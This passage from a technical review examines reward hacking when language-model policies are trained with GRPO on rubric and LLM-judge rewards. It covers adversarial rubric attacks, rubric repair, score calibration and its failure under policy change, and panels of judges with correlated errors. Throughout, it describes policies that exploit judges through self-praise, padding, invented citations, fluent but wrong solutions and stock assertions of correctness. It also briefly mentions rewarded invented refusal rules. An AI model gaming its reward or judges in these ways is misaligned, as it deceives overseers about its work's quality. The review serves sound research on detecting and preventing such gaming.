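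On 45 especially hard tasks, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive answers and penalized hedging had a rate of 64%, matching or beating seven of the eleven rubric writers. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from specific criteria exactly which false claim to make. No attacks succeeded against rubrics based directly on the certificates, though the same certificates also determined what counted as a violation. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5.

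These rates depend heavily on the model that checks for violations. On the same 45 rubrics and attack answers, the exploitation rate was 33.3% when Opus 5 was the checker, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark is therefore better for finding faulty rubrics than for estimating how common they are.

The attacks are also harsher than ordinary training in one respect, because the attacker reads the rubric and a policy normally doesn't. In a smaller test without an attacker, Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks, and a generated rubric picked the best. The rubric picked an honest answer for all 13 tasks that had at least one. However, picking the best of five is much weaker optimization than hundreds of GRPO steps, and Qin and colleagues trained no policies.

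### Repairing the gaps an attacker finds

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use attacks to improve a rubric before training begins. An attacking model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task in an important way. The attack counts only if the training judge gives the answer full marks and a second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms the failure. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision must lower the flawed answer's score, and a reviewer must agree that it preserves the valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted revision.

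On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing an actual bad answer. The gain didn't come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

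Training gains were smaller. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. With the repaired rubrics, Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 30.2% for the original rubrics and 32.4% for the best competitor. Its average on HealthBench-Hard, which was not used in training, rose from 28.9% to 32.2%.

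They call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking, which is fair because the runs were short. Each policy received about 47 updates (2,000 prompts in batches of 128 for three epochs), whereas in Yang, Guo and colleagues' runs the gold score didn't start to fall until step 200 or later. The repairs also depend on the second judge, which runs on the same model as the attacker, so both may fail to detect the same flaws.

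### Comparing the methods

The methods address different exploits, and the researchers looked for hacking with very different degrees of care.

| Method | What it can weaken or prevent | What it leaves open | Check for hacking during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Tricks that depend on one criterion | Tricks that satisfy many criteria at once | Gold judge every 20 steps, mostly for 600 steps |
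| Penalties for known exploits | Exploits that someone has noticed and the judge recognizes | New exploits | Reading answers |
| New criteria during training | Flaws that differ between the compared answers | Flaws that all the answers share | None with a separate gold judge |
| Repair before training | Gaps that an attacker finds | Flaws that the attacker or second judge misses | None; benchmarks after about 47 updates |

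Rubric Dropout is the only method whose effect on the rise and fall of the gold score has been measured. The other methods may prevent particular exploits altogether, which dropout doesn't, but nobody has tested how they affect the gold score over a long training run.

A trainer could combine the methods but would need to exempt penalties, such as one for self-praise, from dropout. Otherwise, a 50% dropout rate would remove the self-praise penalty at half of all steps, while self-praise could still raise scores on the remaining criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest this exemption but did not test it.

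## Calibrating the judge's scores

Calibration adjusts the judge's scores before the trainer uses them. Unlike a change to the rubric, it leaves the judge and its prompt the same. If only 70% of the answers that a judge scores 0.9 are correct, calibration maps 0.9 to 0.7.

Such a mapping might estimate a policy's average quality, which is what an evaluator usually wants, or rank the rollouts for a single prompt, which is what GRPO needs. Landesberg calls these level validity and directional validity and shows that a judge can have either without the other. For example, a judge that gives every answer the average quality for its prompt gets the overall average right, but GRPO learns nothing from it. A judge that scores every answer 0.3 below its true quality ranks the answers correctly but underestimates the average.

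### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Suppose a calibration replaces each score with a × score + b, where a is positive. The group mean becomes a × mean + b and the standard deviation becomes a × standard deviation, so the new advantage is

(a × score + b − a × mean − b) / (a × standard deviation) = (score − mean) / standard deviation

An increasing linear rescaling of the judge's scores leaves the advantage unchanged, so GRPO makes the same update. *SetGRPO* (2026) tested four such rescalings on fixed groups of responses and found no material change. If a judge only passes or fails answers, every increasing mapping of its scores is linear, because a straight line fits any two points.

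With finer scores, an increasing mapping can also stretch some differences and shrink others. This changes the size of the advantages but not the order of the rollouts. In the earlier example of four rollouts, self-praise lifted B's score to 0.78, above the 0.74 of the better rollout D. No increasing mapping can rank D above B again. At most, it can flatten that part of the scale so that B and D tie, in which case GRPO reinforces the self-praising answer as much as the better one.

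Stretching can also do harm. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) compares several ways of transforming rewards within a group and warns that steep transformations are more sensitive to scores that are wrongly high. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that when a group contains only two rollouts, the advantages depend only on which score is higher. The shape of the transformation therefore doesn't matter for groups of that size.

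Landesberg tested an increasing mapping of judges' scores on fixed answers that Llama models had written to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Averaged over five judges, the mapping raised the overall correlation between scores and reference labels by 23%, but the benefit of picking the highest-scoring answer to each prompt fell by 0.3%.

Rescaling does matter in some training setups. If the trainer uses a threshold to turn scores into rewards, rescaling can move answers across it. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, so halving the scores halves the update. Scale also matters when the trainer adds the judge's score to another reward, or to other judges' scores, before computing advantages. Say the judge gives two rollouts 0.8 and 0.6, and a formatting reward gives them 0 and 0.1. The first rollout leads 0.8 to 0.7. If calibration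 multiplies the judge's scores by 0.4, the second leads 0.34 to 0.32. *MO-GRPO* (2025) avoids this by standardizing each reward separately before adding them. Rescaling doesn't help the trainer tell B's self-praise from real quality in any of these cases.

### Adding features of the answer

A mapping can rank D above B only if it uses something besides the score, or if it gives some high scores a lower value than slightly smaller ones. Lowering the value of high scores would also penalize the best honest answers, so the natural choice is to add features of the answer, usually its length.

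Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, calibrate the judge's scores in two stages. They first use a flexible curve to predict quality from the judge's score and the answer's length, then apply an increasing mapping to the prediction. In their tests, raw scores ranked two policies correctly 90.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a mapping of the score alone and 94.4% for a mapping that included length.

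For answers to the same prompt, the evidence for adding length is mixed. In Landesberg's comparison of five judges, adding length raised the benefit of picking the top answer by 2.6% but made the scores order two answers correctly 3.7% less often. Landesberg attributes this to length breaking many ties between scores, but not reliably in favor of the better answer.

In training, the features that the mapping omits are the bigger problem. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 for padding and 0.2 for self-praise, and a mapping fitted on length removes the padding bonus completely but leaves the self-praise bonus. Training then reinforces self-praise, because rollouts that contain it still get an undeserved 0.2. This happens even if the policy never learns to get around the length adjustment.

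A mapping can even create a bias that the judge didn't have, because it can use features that predict quality without causing it. Suppose that among the starting policy's answers with a judge score of 0.7, 80% of those that cite a source are correct, compared with 60% of the rest. A mapping that uses citations will score the answers that cite a source 0.2 higher. This is accurate for the starting policy's answers. But when the mapped score becomes the training reward, it rewards the policy for inventing sources, and the mapping still adds 0.2 after citations no longer predict correctness.

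### When a pass stops meaning what it did

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and half of the starting policy's answers are correct. Of every 100 answers, the judge passes 45 correct ones and 5 wrong ones, so an answer that passes has a 90% chance of being correct. A trainer who checks this on labeled answers from this policy will find the judge well calibrated.

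During training, the policy then learns to give a kind of wrong answer that the judge passes 95% of the time, and this kind comes to make up 60% of its wrong answers. The judge now passes 61% of wrong answers (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 10%). If half of all answers are still correct, it passes 45 correct and 30.5 wrong ones out of every 100. An answer that passes now has about a 60% chance of being correct, although nobody has changed the judge, its prompt or the questions.

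Landesberg and Narayan call this transport failure and distinguish it from distribution shift, in which the prompts change. Transport failure can happen with identical prompts, because the new policy writes a different kind of answer and the judge's bias affects that kind differently. The same score then corresponds to a different level of quality.

Landesberg and Narayan propose testing the old mapping on each new policy. The evaluator gets gold labels for a small sample of the policy's answers, subtracts the calibrated score from each label, and averages these residuals. If the average is close to zero, the old mapping still gives the right average quality. If not, the evaluator must recalibrate or stop reporting absolute quality. They recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. In the example, the old mapping puts the policy's average quality at 70% when it is really 50%, so the average residual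 is −0.20. With 50 labels, its standard error would be about 0.07, and the test would probably detect the failure.

They tried the test on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5, which costs 16 times as much, supplying the gold labels. They fitted the mapping on answers from Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on four other policies. The mapping still worked for the same model sampled again, for that model with a different system prompt, and for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a policy told to write confusing, unhelpful answers. The calibrated scores overstated the quality of those answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 0.065 even after calibration.

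In comparisons of ordinary models, calibration reduced the error in estimated quality by 72%, which clearly justified collecting the labels it required. The usual 95% confidence intervals around uncalibrated averages never contained the true value, while intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the mapping contained it about 95% of the time.

However, none of these policies had trained on the judge's scores. The three that passed are close relatives of the model that supplied the calibration data, and the one that failed was designed to perform badly. An optimized policy falls between these cases, because its answers are meant to look good but may not be. Its scores may also be higher than any in the calibration data. The kind of increasing mapping Landesberg and Narayan use is flat above that range, so it would assign all of those answers the same value.

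An average residual of zero is also weaker evidence in training than in evaluation. Suppose the calibrated judge overrates self-praising answers by 0.1 and underrates plain ones, which are equally common, by 0.1. The residuals cancel and the policy passes the test, but the next update favors self-praise. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately within ten bands of the score. A trainer should also check them separately for any feature that is becoming more common in the policy's answers.

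### Correcting for known error rates

For pass/fail judges there is an alternative that needs only two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate both from human-labeled answers and then use a formula from medical screening:

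estimated accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Getting a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 labels when the judge's sensitivity is 90%, its specificity is 70% and the pass rate is 30%.

This method is attractive because it tolerates a change in the share of correct answers. The probability that a passed answer is correct depends on that share, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity need not. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the true accuracy of the tested answers at 50% and varied the accuracy of the labeled ones from 25% to 75%. Only their estimate stayed unbiased among the correction methods they compared. In Landesberg and Narayan's data, a mismatch of that kind biased their mapping by up to 0.14 and the formula by less than 0.007. When the shares matched, their mapping was far more precise, with a typical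 error of 0.004 compared with 0.061 for the formula.

The formula fails if the judge's error rates on correct or wrong answers change. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length or style could cause such a change and suggest estimating the error rates separately for, say, short and long answers. The table applies both methods to the example above and to a policy that has really improved, using the error rates and the mapping from before training.

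| | Before training | After hacking | After real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Wrong answers the judge passes | 10% | 61% | 10% |
| Answers the judge passes | 50% | 75.5% | 74% |
| Accuracy according to the old mapping | 50% | 70% | 69% |
| Accuracy according to the formula | 50% | 82% | 80% |

The formula's estimate is exactly right for the policy that improved. For the policy that hacked the judge, the estimate is further off than the raw pass rate, because the formula attributes the extra passes to correct answers and scales them up. The two policies have almost the same values in every row that a trainer could compute without new labels.

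The formula also doesn't help GRPO. Applied to a single verdict, it turns a pass into 1.125 and a fail into −0.125, a linear rescaling. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* cites work that corrects rewards or gradients for a verifier's errors, including random ones, but in GRPO a correction that uses the same two numbers for every rollout cancels out.

### How well mappings carry over to new tasks

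*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives some idea of how often an old recalibration mapping does harm. Afrin and Shihab asked 13 judges for the probability that an answer was correct, in eight domains including math, code and summarization. They fitted mappings in one domain and applied them in another, for 1,176 transfers in all.

Their main comparison covers 448 transfers with eight small judges. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of the judge's probability by one constant and adds another, made the probabilities less accurate in 34% of transfers when it was fitted in the old domain. Temperature scaling, which only divides the log-odds by a constant, made them less accurate in 13% of transfers when fitted in the old domain and in 9% when fitted on just 16 labels from the new domain. Four somewhat larger judges had better probabilities to begin with,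 and Platt scaling fitted in the old domain made those probabilities less accurate in 55% of transfers.

Afrin and Shihab also looked for a warning sign that would need fewer labels. The obvious candidate, the difference between domains in the share of correct answers, had a correlation of only 0.25 with the harm from Platt scaling, and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. They prove that every method needs at least one of labels or assumptions. If 25% of the new answers are correct in one case and 75% in another, and the answers and scores look the same in both, any single estimate of that share is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

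The harm rates from these transfers don't apply to training, because the transfers change the prompts as well as the answers and no policy was optimizing against the judges. Each transfer also used only 24 test answers. The proof does apply to training, so a trainer can't determine from scores alone whether a mapping still holds.

Better probabilities didn't always lead to better decisions either. In one test, each judge accepted an answer if its probability was at least 0.5. Recalibrating the judges on other domains cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and made the decisions worse on average. A trainer who uses such a threshold to assign rewards could leave many correct answers unrewarded after recalibration.

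### A mapping that held during training

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) provides the best evidence that calibration can last. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration on the policy's own rollouts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on math problems with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the rewards mattered. The judge, a 27-billion-parameter model with an added output layer, estimated the probability that the final answer was correct without seeing the answer key. They averaged this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then applied Platt scaling, which they had fitted on 1,024 labeled answers from four other models and did not change during training.

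A program checked all 25,600 rollouts in each run against the answer key to get true labels. To measure calibration error, Agnihotri and Kapoor sorted the rollouts into ten bands by score and averaged the gap between each band's mean score and its share of correct answers. The error was 0.074 for the judge with the added layer and 0.141 for a softmax judge, which used the same base model without that layer and read the probabilities of its next word. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy.

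The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 also rose, from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the answer key and 72.8% for random rewards. Its answers became about a quarter longer, but this also happened when training on the answer key, so the added length was probably not an exploit.

Calibration does not always fail as soon as the policy changes. The mapping came from other models' answers and still fitted a policy that was learning from it. The labels came from an answer key, so the doubts about gold judges do not apply.

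Agnihotri and Kapoor's result is weaker evidence that calibration protects against hacking. The softmax judge used the same averaging and the same kind of Platt scaling as their own judge, so calibration can't explain why it did worse. The likely reason is that their judge has an added output layer, which makes it a better judge. They didn't train a policy on their own judge's uncalibrated scores, and Platt scaling with a positive slope can't change how a judge ranks the rollouts. The policy trained with the softmax judge reached 75.5%, and the difference of 1.3 points could be chance because there was only one run with each judge.

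The run also lasted only 100 steps, and in most of the hacked CHERRL runs, hacking began later than that. The judge was about 16 times as large as the policy. Checking whether a math answer is correct is also a narrower task than deciding whether medical advice is good, and tone and layout have less room to sway the judge. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that a strong judge's calibration can survive 100 steps of training a small policy on problems with definite answers.

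In a second experiment, the same mapping failed within 50 steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy on 1,758 problems that it mostly got wrong, and gave partial credit for correct steps. The judge's average probability of correctness was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Accuracy on MATH-500 reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when they trained with the answer key instead.

This doesn't look like hacking, because the judge accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout. In Landesberg and Narayan's terms, the prompts had changed. The researchers had fitted the mapping on problems of mixed difficulty, but here 83% of the answers were wrong, so the same score meant a lower chance that an answer was correct. A correction based on sensitivity and specificity would have worked if the judge's error rates for correct and wrong answers had stayed the same.

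### Fresh labels during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems. On code, where their mapping from math worked worst, 100 labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. Afrin and Shihab's results suggest that a mapping with a single constant works better when there are as few as 16 labels.

A hundred labels can be enough to repair a mapping that is wrong about most answers, but they are often too few to detect an exploit that is just starting to spread. Suppose only 10% of the wrong answers in the pass/fail example are of the new kind, instead of 60%. The average residual is then −0.034, and a trainer would need roughly 800 randomly chosen answers to detect it 80% of the time. Labeling only answers the judge passed would reduce the number needed to about 220, because the exploits are concentrated among those answers.

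How often to recalibrate depends on how fast exploits spread. In one CHERRL setting, rewarded words became three times as common in under 30 steps, so a trainer who refitted the mapping every 100 steps could miss the whole rise. Labeling 200 answers every 20 steps would take 6,000 labels over a 600-step run. A gold judge could supply them, but the mapping would then reproduce the gold judge's errors. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, for example, recalibrating on gpt-oss-120b's scores would have left the high rewards for the invented refusal rules in place.

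Between refits, the policy trains on an outdated mapping, and any new exploit earns full reward until the next refit. Even a perfect refit may not change what the policy learns. After the hack in the example, refitting on new labels would lower the value of a pass from 0.90 to 0.60 and raise the value of a fail from 0.10 to 0.20, but GRPO's advantages would not change. Without division by the standard deviation, the update would shrink by about half but still reinforce the same answers.

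The new labels could change the policy's direction only if the mapping included a feature that identifies the new kind of answer. The mapping would then give passed answers of that kind a score of 0 and other passed answers about 0.96. To find that feature, someone would have to read the wrongly passed answers and work out what they have in common. Even without such a feature, the labels show that the policy's true accuracy is 50%, not 70%, which is reason enough to stop the run.

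## Panels of judges and the errors they share

Calibration needs fresh labels to correct a judge that has gone wrong. A panel relies on other judges instead, assuming they won't all go wrong on the same answers. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed panels for evaluation. Across three judging setups and six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge. It also showed less bias toward its members' own models and cost less than a seventh as much.

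The reasoning behind panels goes back to an 18th-century theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. If nine judges each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. If they all err on the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

### Shared and individual bias

Judge j's bias toward an answer has two parts:

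bⱼ(x, y) = s(x, y) + uⱼ(x, y)

Here s is the average bias of all the judges a trainer might pick, and uⱼ is the difference between judge j's bias and that average. Averaging k judges leaves s unchanged. If the uⱼ are independent, the typical size of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

Suppose every judge adds 0.10 for a closing summary, and each also adds 0.30 for a favorite phrase that the others ignore. Averaging the scores of five such judges reduces the bonus for each phrase to 0.06 but leaves the bonus for the summary at 0.10. Under a KL penalty with weight 0.1, and before rescaling, a favorite phrase makes an answer 20 times as likely in the ideal policy with one judge and 1.8 times as likely with five. The summary makes an answer 2.7 times as likely in both cases, so the strongest incentive is the phrase with one judge and the summary with five.

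Averaging doesn't entirely remove the individual biases. A policy that learned all five phrases would still earn the full 0.30, though it would have to discover each phrase separately, for a smaller reward each time. Averaging also doesn't change how much a shared bias is rewarded relative to quality. If a summary earns the same reward as a real improvement of 0.10 with one judge, it also does with nine.

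In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyze the ideal policy under a KL penalty when the reward is the average of n reward models drawn independently from the same pool. They prove that the policy's true quality approaches that of a policy trained on the pool's average reward, at a rate of 1/√n. If the pool's average is unbiased, the policy trained on it is the best achievable. Otherwise, adding reward models brings the policy closer to one that exploits the shared bias. The paper's experiments don't include ensembles.

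### Nine judges, two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent AI judges are of one another. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391.

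A standard formula from survey sampling turns this into a number of effective votes. Averaging k equally correlated errors leaves (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)/k of a single judge's error variance, while averaging n independent errors leaves 1/n. Setting the two equal gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

More judges would hardly help, because at this correlation the effective number of independent judges can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, and the first five judges already provide 1.96.

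The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Using judges from different companies did little to prevent shared errors, as the two most correlated judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). Asking the judges to reason first didn't help either, and lowered the panel to 1.94 effective votes. On RewardBench's answer pairs, the panel had 1.99 effective votes.

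The estimate of two votes depends on how the panel is measured. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) again found about two effective votes among 32 judges when it counted only whether verdicts were right or wrong. The panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people when measured by how closely its votes matched the spread of human opinion, and 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by the diversity of its errors.

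They also replaced up to two of the most accurate judges in small panels with weaker ones, which raised diversity by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. This fits with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. A trainer who fills a panel from the top of a leaderboard will therefore probably get judges whose votes are redundant.

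Rubric grading adds another source of shared error, because all the judges read the same criteria. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families does not restore independence when the judges share a prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge. Its results could not show whether the cause was the judges' training or unstated conventions in the rubrics.

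### Whether training raises or lowers the number

Kohli's correlation of 0.391 was measured on fixed questions, and it may not be the right figure for GRPO even before training starts. It includes errors on questions that mislead every judge. GRPO cancels any error that is the same for every rollout of a prompt, so the relevant correlation is between the judges' errors on different rollouts within a group. That correlation could be higher or lower than 0.391.

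Training on the panel's average will probably lower the number of effective votes. Suppose nine judges each pass 20% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, so the panel has nine effective votes. The policy then learns a trick that gets past every judge and uses it in half of its wrong answers. Each judge now passes 60% of the wrong answers, the correlation between the judges' errors is 0.67, and the panel has only 1.4 effective votes. If the policy uses the trick in all of its wrong answers, every judge passes all of them and the correlation is undefined, so a trainer who tracks effective votes should also track pass rates.

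Training against a single judge should have the opposite effect, because the policy picks up quirks that the other judges don't share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) observed this with reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. As they trained a policy against one reward model, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers agreed less on average, especially under a weak KL penalty. Nobody seems to have tracked effective votes while a panel supplied the reward.

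### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers tried combining reward models before they tried combining prompted judges. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. They also flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

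When the best of up to 12,500 samples was selected, using the panel's minimum score or penalizing disagreement eliminated the fall in the gold score. Using the mean score did not eliminate it when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning with PPO, using the minimum or penalizing disagreement reduced the fall, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably limited how much the policy improved.

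Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, so they could compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members didn't. The ensembles with separately pretrained members did better. With the largest models, summaries picked by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared pretraining and 90% for one that didn't. It made little difference whether the ensembles combined scores using the mean, the median or more cautious rules.

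But even the more diverse ensembles failed to stop several exploits. Policies trained to be helpful came to write about half of their answers as lists, though only 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source, but when the reward was factual consistency, they became short and left out numbers. In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree about borderline answers but extrapolate in the same wrong direction on answers far from their training data, the kind that optimization leads the policy to produce.

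Those ensembles shared their preference data and their architecture, so a panel of separately developed language models might do better. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested this on grade-school math in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They rewarded their policy, Qwen3-4B, according to the probability that a judge answered "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. With the policy's own current weights as the judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but in a longer run it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

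They then added Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models as judges. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found templates that most of the judges scored highly. The reward was the mean of the judges' log-probabilities, which comes close to giving each judge a veto. If three judges assign a probability of 0.9 and one assigns 0.01, the combined probability is 0.29, compared with an ordinary average of 0.68. Overly lenient averaging therefore didn't cause the collapse. However, the judges were small, and one of them was the policy itself.

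Wang's single-judge runs also suggest that judges share errors. Policies fooled judges from several families with the same kind of answer, a fluent solution with a mistake in it. In one example, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

### RaRE: weighting by confidence and dropping disagreements

*Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), which shares its main title with Soumik's paper, is the most detailed study of panels as rubric rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 100 steps, using Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science rubrics. In each domain, five runs each used a single judge, and others used two.

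Their method, RaRE, adds two steps to a plain average. The first weights each judge by its confidence. Each judge rates the answer from 1 to 5, and the method reads the probability the judge assigned to each rating. From these it computes an expected rating and a variance:

confidence = 1 / (1 + variance)

Suppose one judge assigns a 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a rating of 5. Its expected rating is 4.1 and its confidence is 0.92. A second judge assigns equal probability to 2 and 4, so its expected rating is 3, and its confidence is 0.5. Weighted by confidence, the average rating is 3.71, compared with 3.55 without weights.

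The second step drops rollouts on which the judges disagree. In the medical runs, if their ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points, the rollout receives the average reward of the rest of its group. Its advantage is then zero, so the update neither reinforces nor discourages it. The two judges above differ by 1.1 points, so their rollout would barely stay in.

The table shows HealthBench scores assigned by GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the training judges, and by GLM-5.3-Flash, which was not. The untrained model scored 0.257 with GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

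| Judges supplying the reward | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini + DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | – |
| Gemini + DeepSeek, average and dropping | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek + GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights | 0.330 | – |
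| DeepSeek + GPT-4o-mini, weights and dropping (RaRE) | 0.364 | 0.355 |

The plain average scored between its two members, as expected if averaging a good judge with a worse one dilutes the good one. RaRE beat every individual judge under both graders. The second column also has the best evidence that the panel removed individual bias. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini alone lost 3.1 points when a different model graded it, while the RaRE policy, trained on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek together, lost 0.9. But the Gemini and DeepSeek panel scored below DeepSeek alone under the outside grader, so dropping disagreements does not reliably make a panel better than its best member.

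The size of the gain is open to doubt. The HealthBench results appear to come from one training run per reward, and the published intervals account only for the choice of prompts. Changing the dropping threshold also had an erratic effect. On 1,000 prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek panel scored 0.314 without dropping, 0.301 with a threshold of 25%, 0.330 at 30% and 0.273 at 35%. The 35% threshold dropped only 2% of rollouts, so it's hard to see why it would have lowered the score by about 0.04. Differences of this size may just be variation between training runs.

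On GPQA-Diamond, with five runs per reward and an answer key, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Longer answers under every judge

Liu, Harrington and colleagues also report how long the answers became under four of the single judges:

| Training judge | Average length in characters | Answers of 4,000 characters or more |
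|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,742 | 97.0% |

Answers grew longer under all of these judges, which come from three companies. Much of the extra text seems to have been unnecessary. With a length penalty added to the GPT-4o-mini run, answers averaged 1,815 characters and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314, although this evaluation favored short answers because it cut them off at 1,024 tokens.

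Length is therefore a good candidate for the shared part, s. Averaging any of these judges would still leave an incentive to write more, and a disagreement filter wouldn't flag padding that both judges reward. The rubrics may be as much the source as the judges, since all the runs used the same criteria and, as Mahmoud and colleagues found, such rubrics mostly reward inclusion. In that case, adding judges wouldn't help either, but a length penalty would.

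### Which exploits each rule stops

Suppose four judges grade an answer that deserves 0.5. Any judges fooled by an exploit give it 0.9, and the others give it 0.5. Under unanimity, an answer passes only if every judge gives it at least 0.7. The disagreement filter drops any rollout on which two judges' scores differ by more than 0.3.

| Rule | Exploit fools one judge | Fools three | Fools all four |
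|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | gains 0.10 | gains 0.30 | gains 0.40 |
| Minimum | gains nothing | gains nothing | gains 0.40 |
| Unanimity | fails | fails | passes |
| Disagreement filter | dropped | dropped | gains 0.40 |

Training on a panel is likely to lead to the case in the last column, where all four rules fail. The stricter rules block the easier exploits first and may delay hacking, but they also have drawbacks.

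Requiring every judge to approve an answer rejects more good answers than a single judge would. If four judges each wrongly fail 10% of good answers, and their errors are independent, only 66% of good answers pass. This may be acceptable when the aim is to keep bad output out, as in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), which accepts a database query only if every judge approves it. In GRPO, the extra failures also leave more groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from those groups.

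Taking the minimum of the judges' ratings means using the strictest judge's rating. In four additional two-judge runs by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, about a quarter of rollouts exceeded the disagreement threshold, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of these. Taking the minimum would have meant using DeepSeek's rating in nearly all of them. That is an improvement if DeepSeek is right, but the policy can then exploit DeepSeek's biases as easily as if DeepSeek were the only judge.

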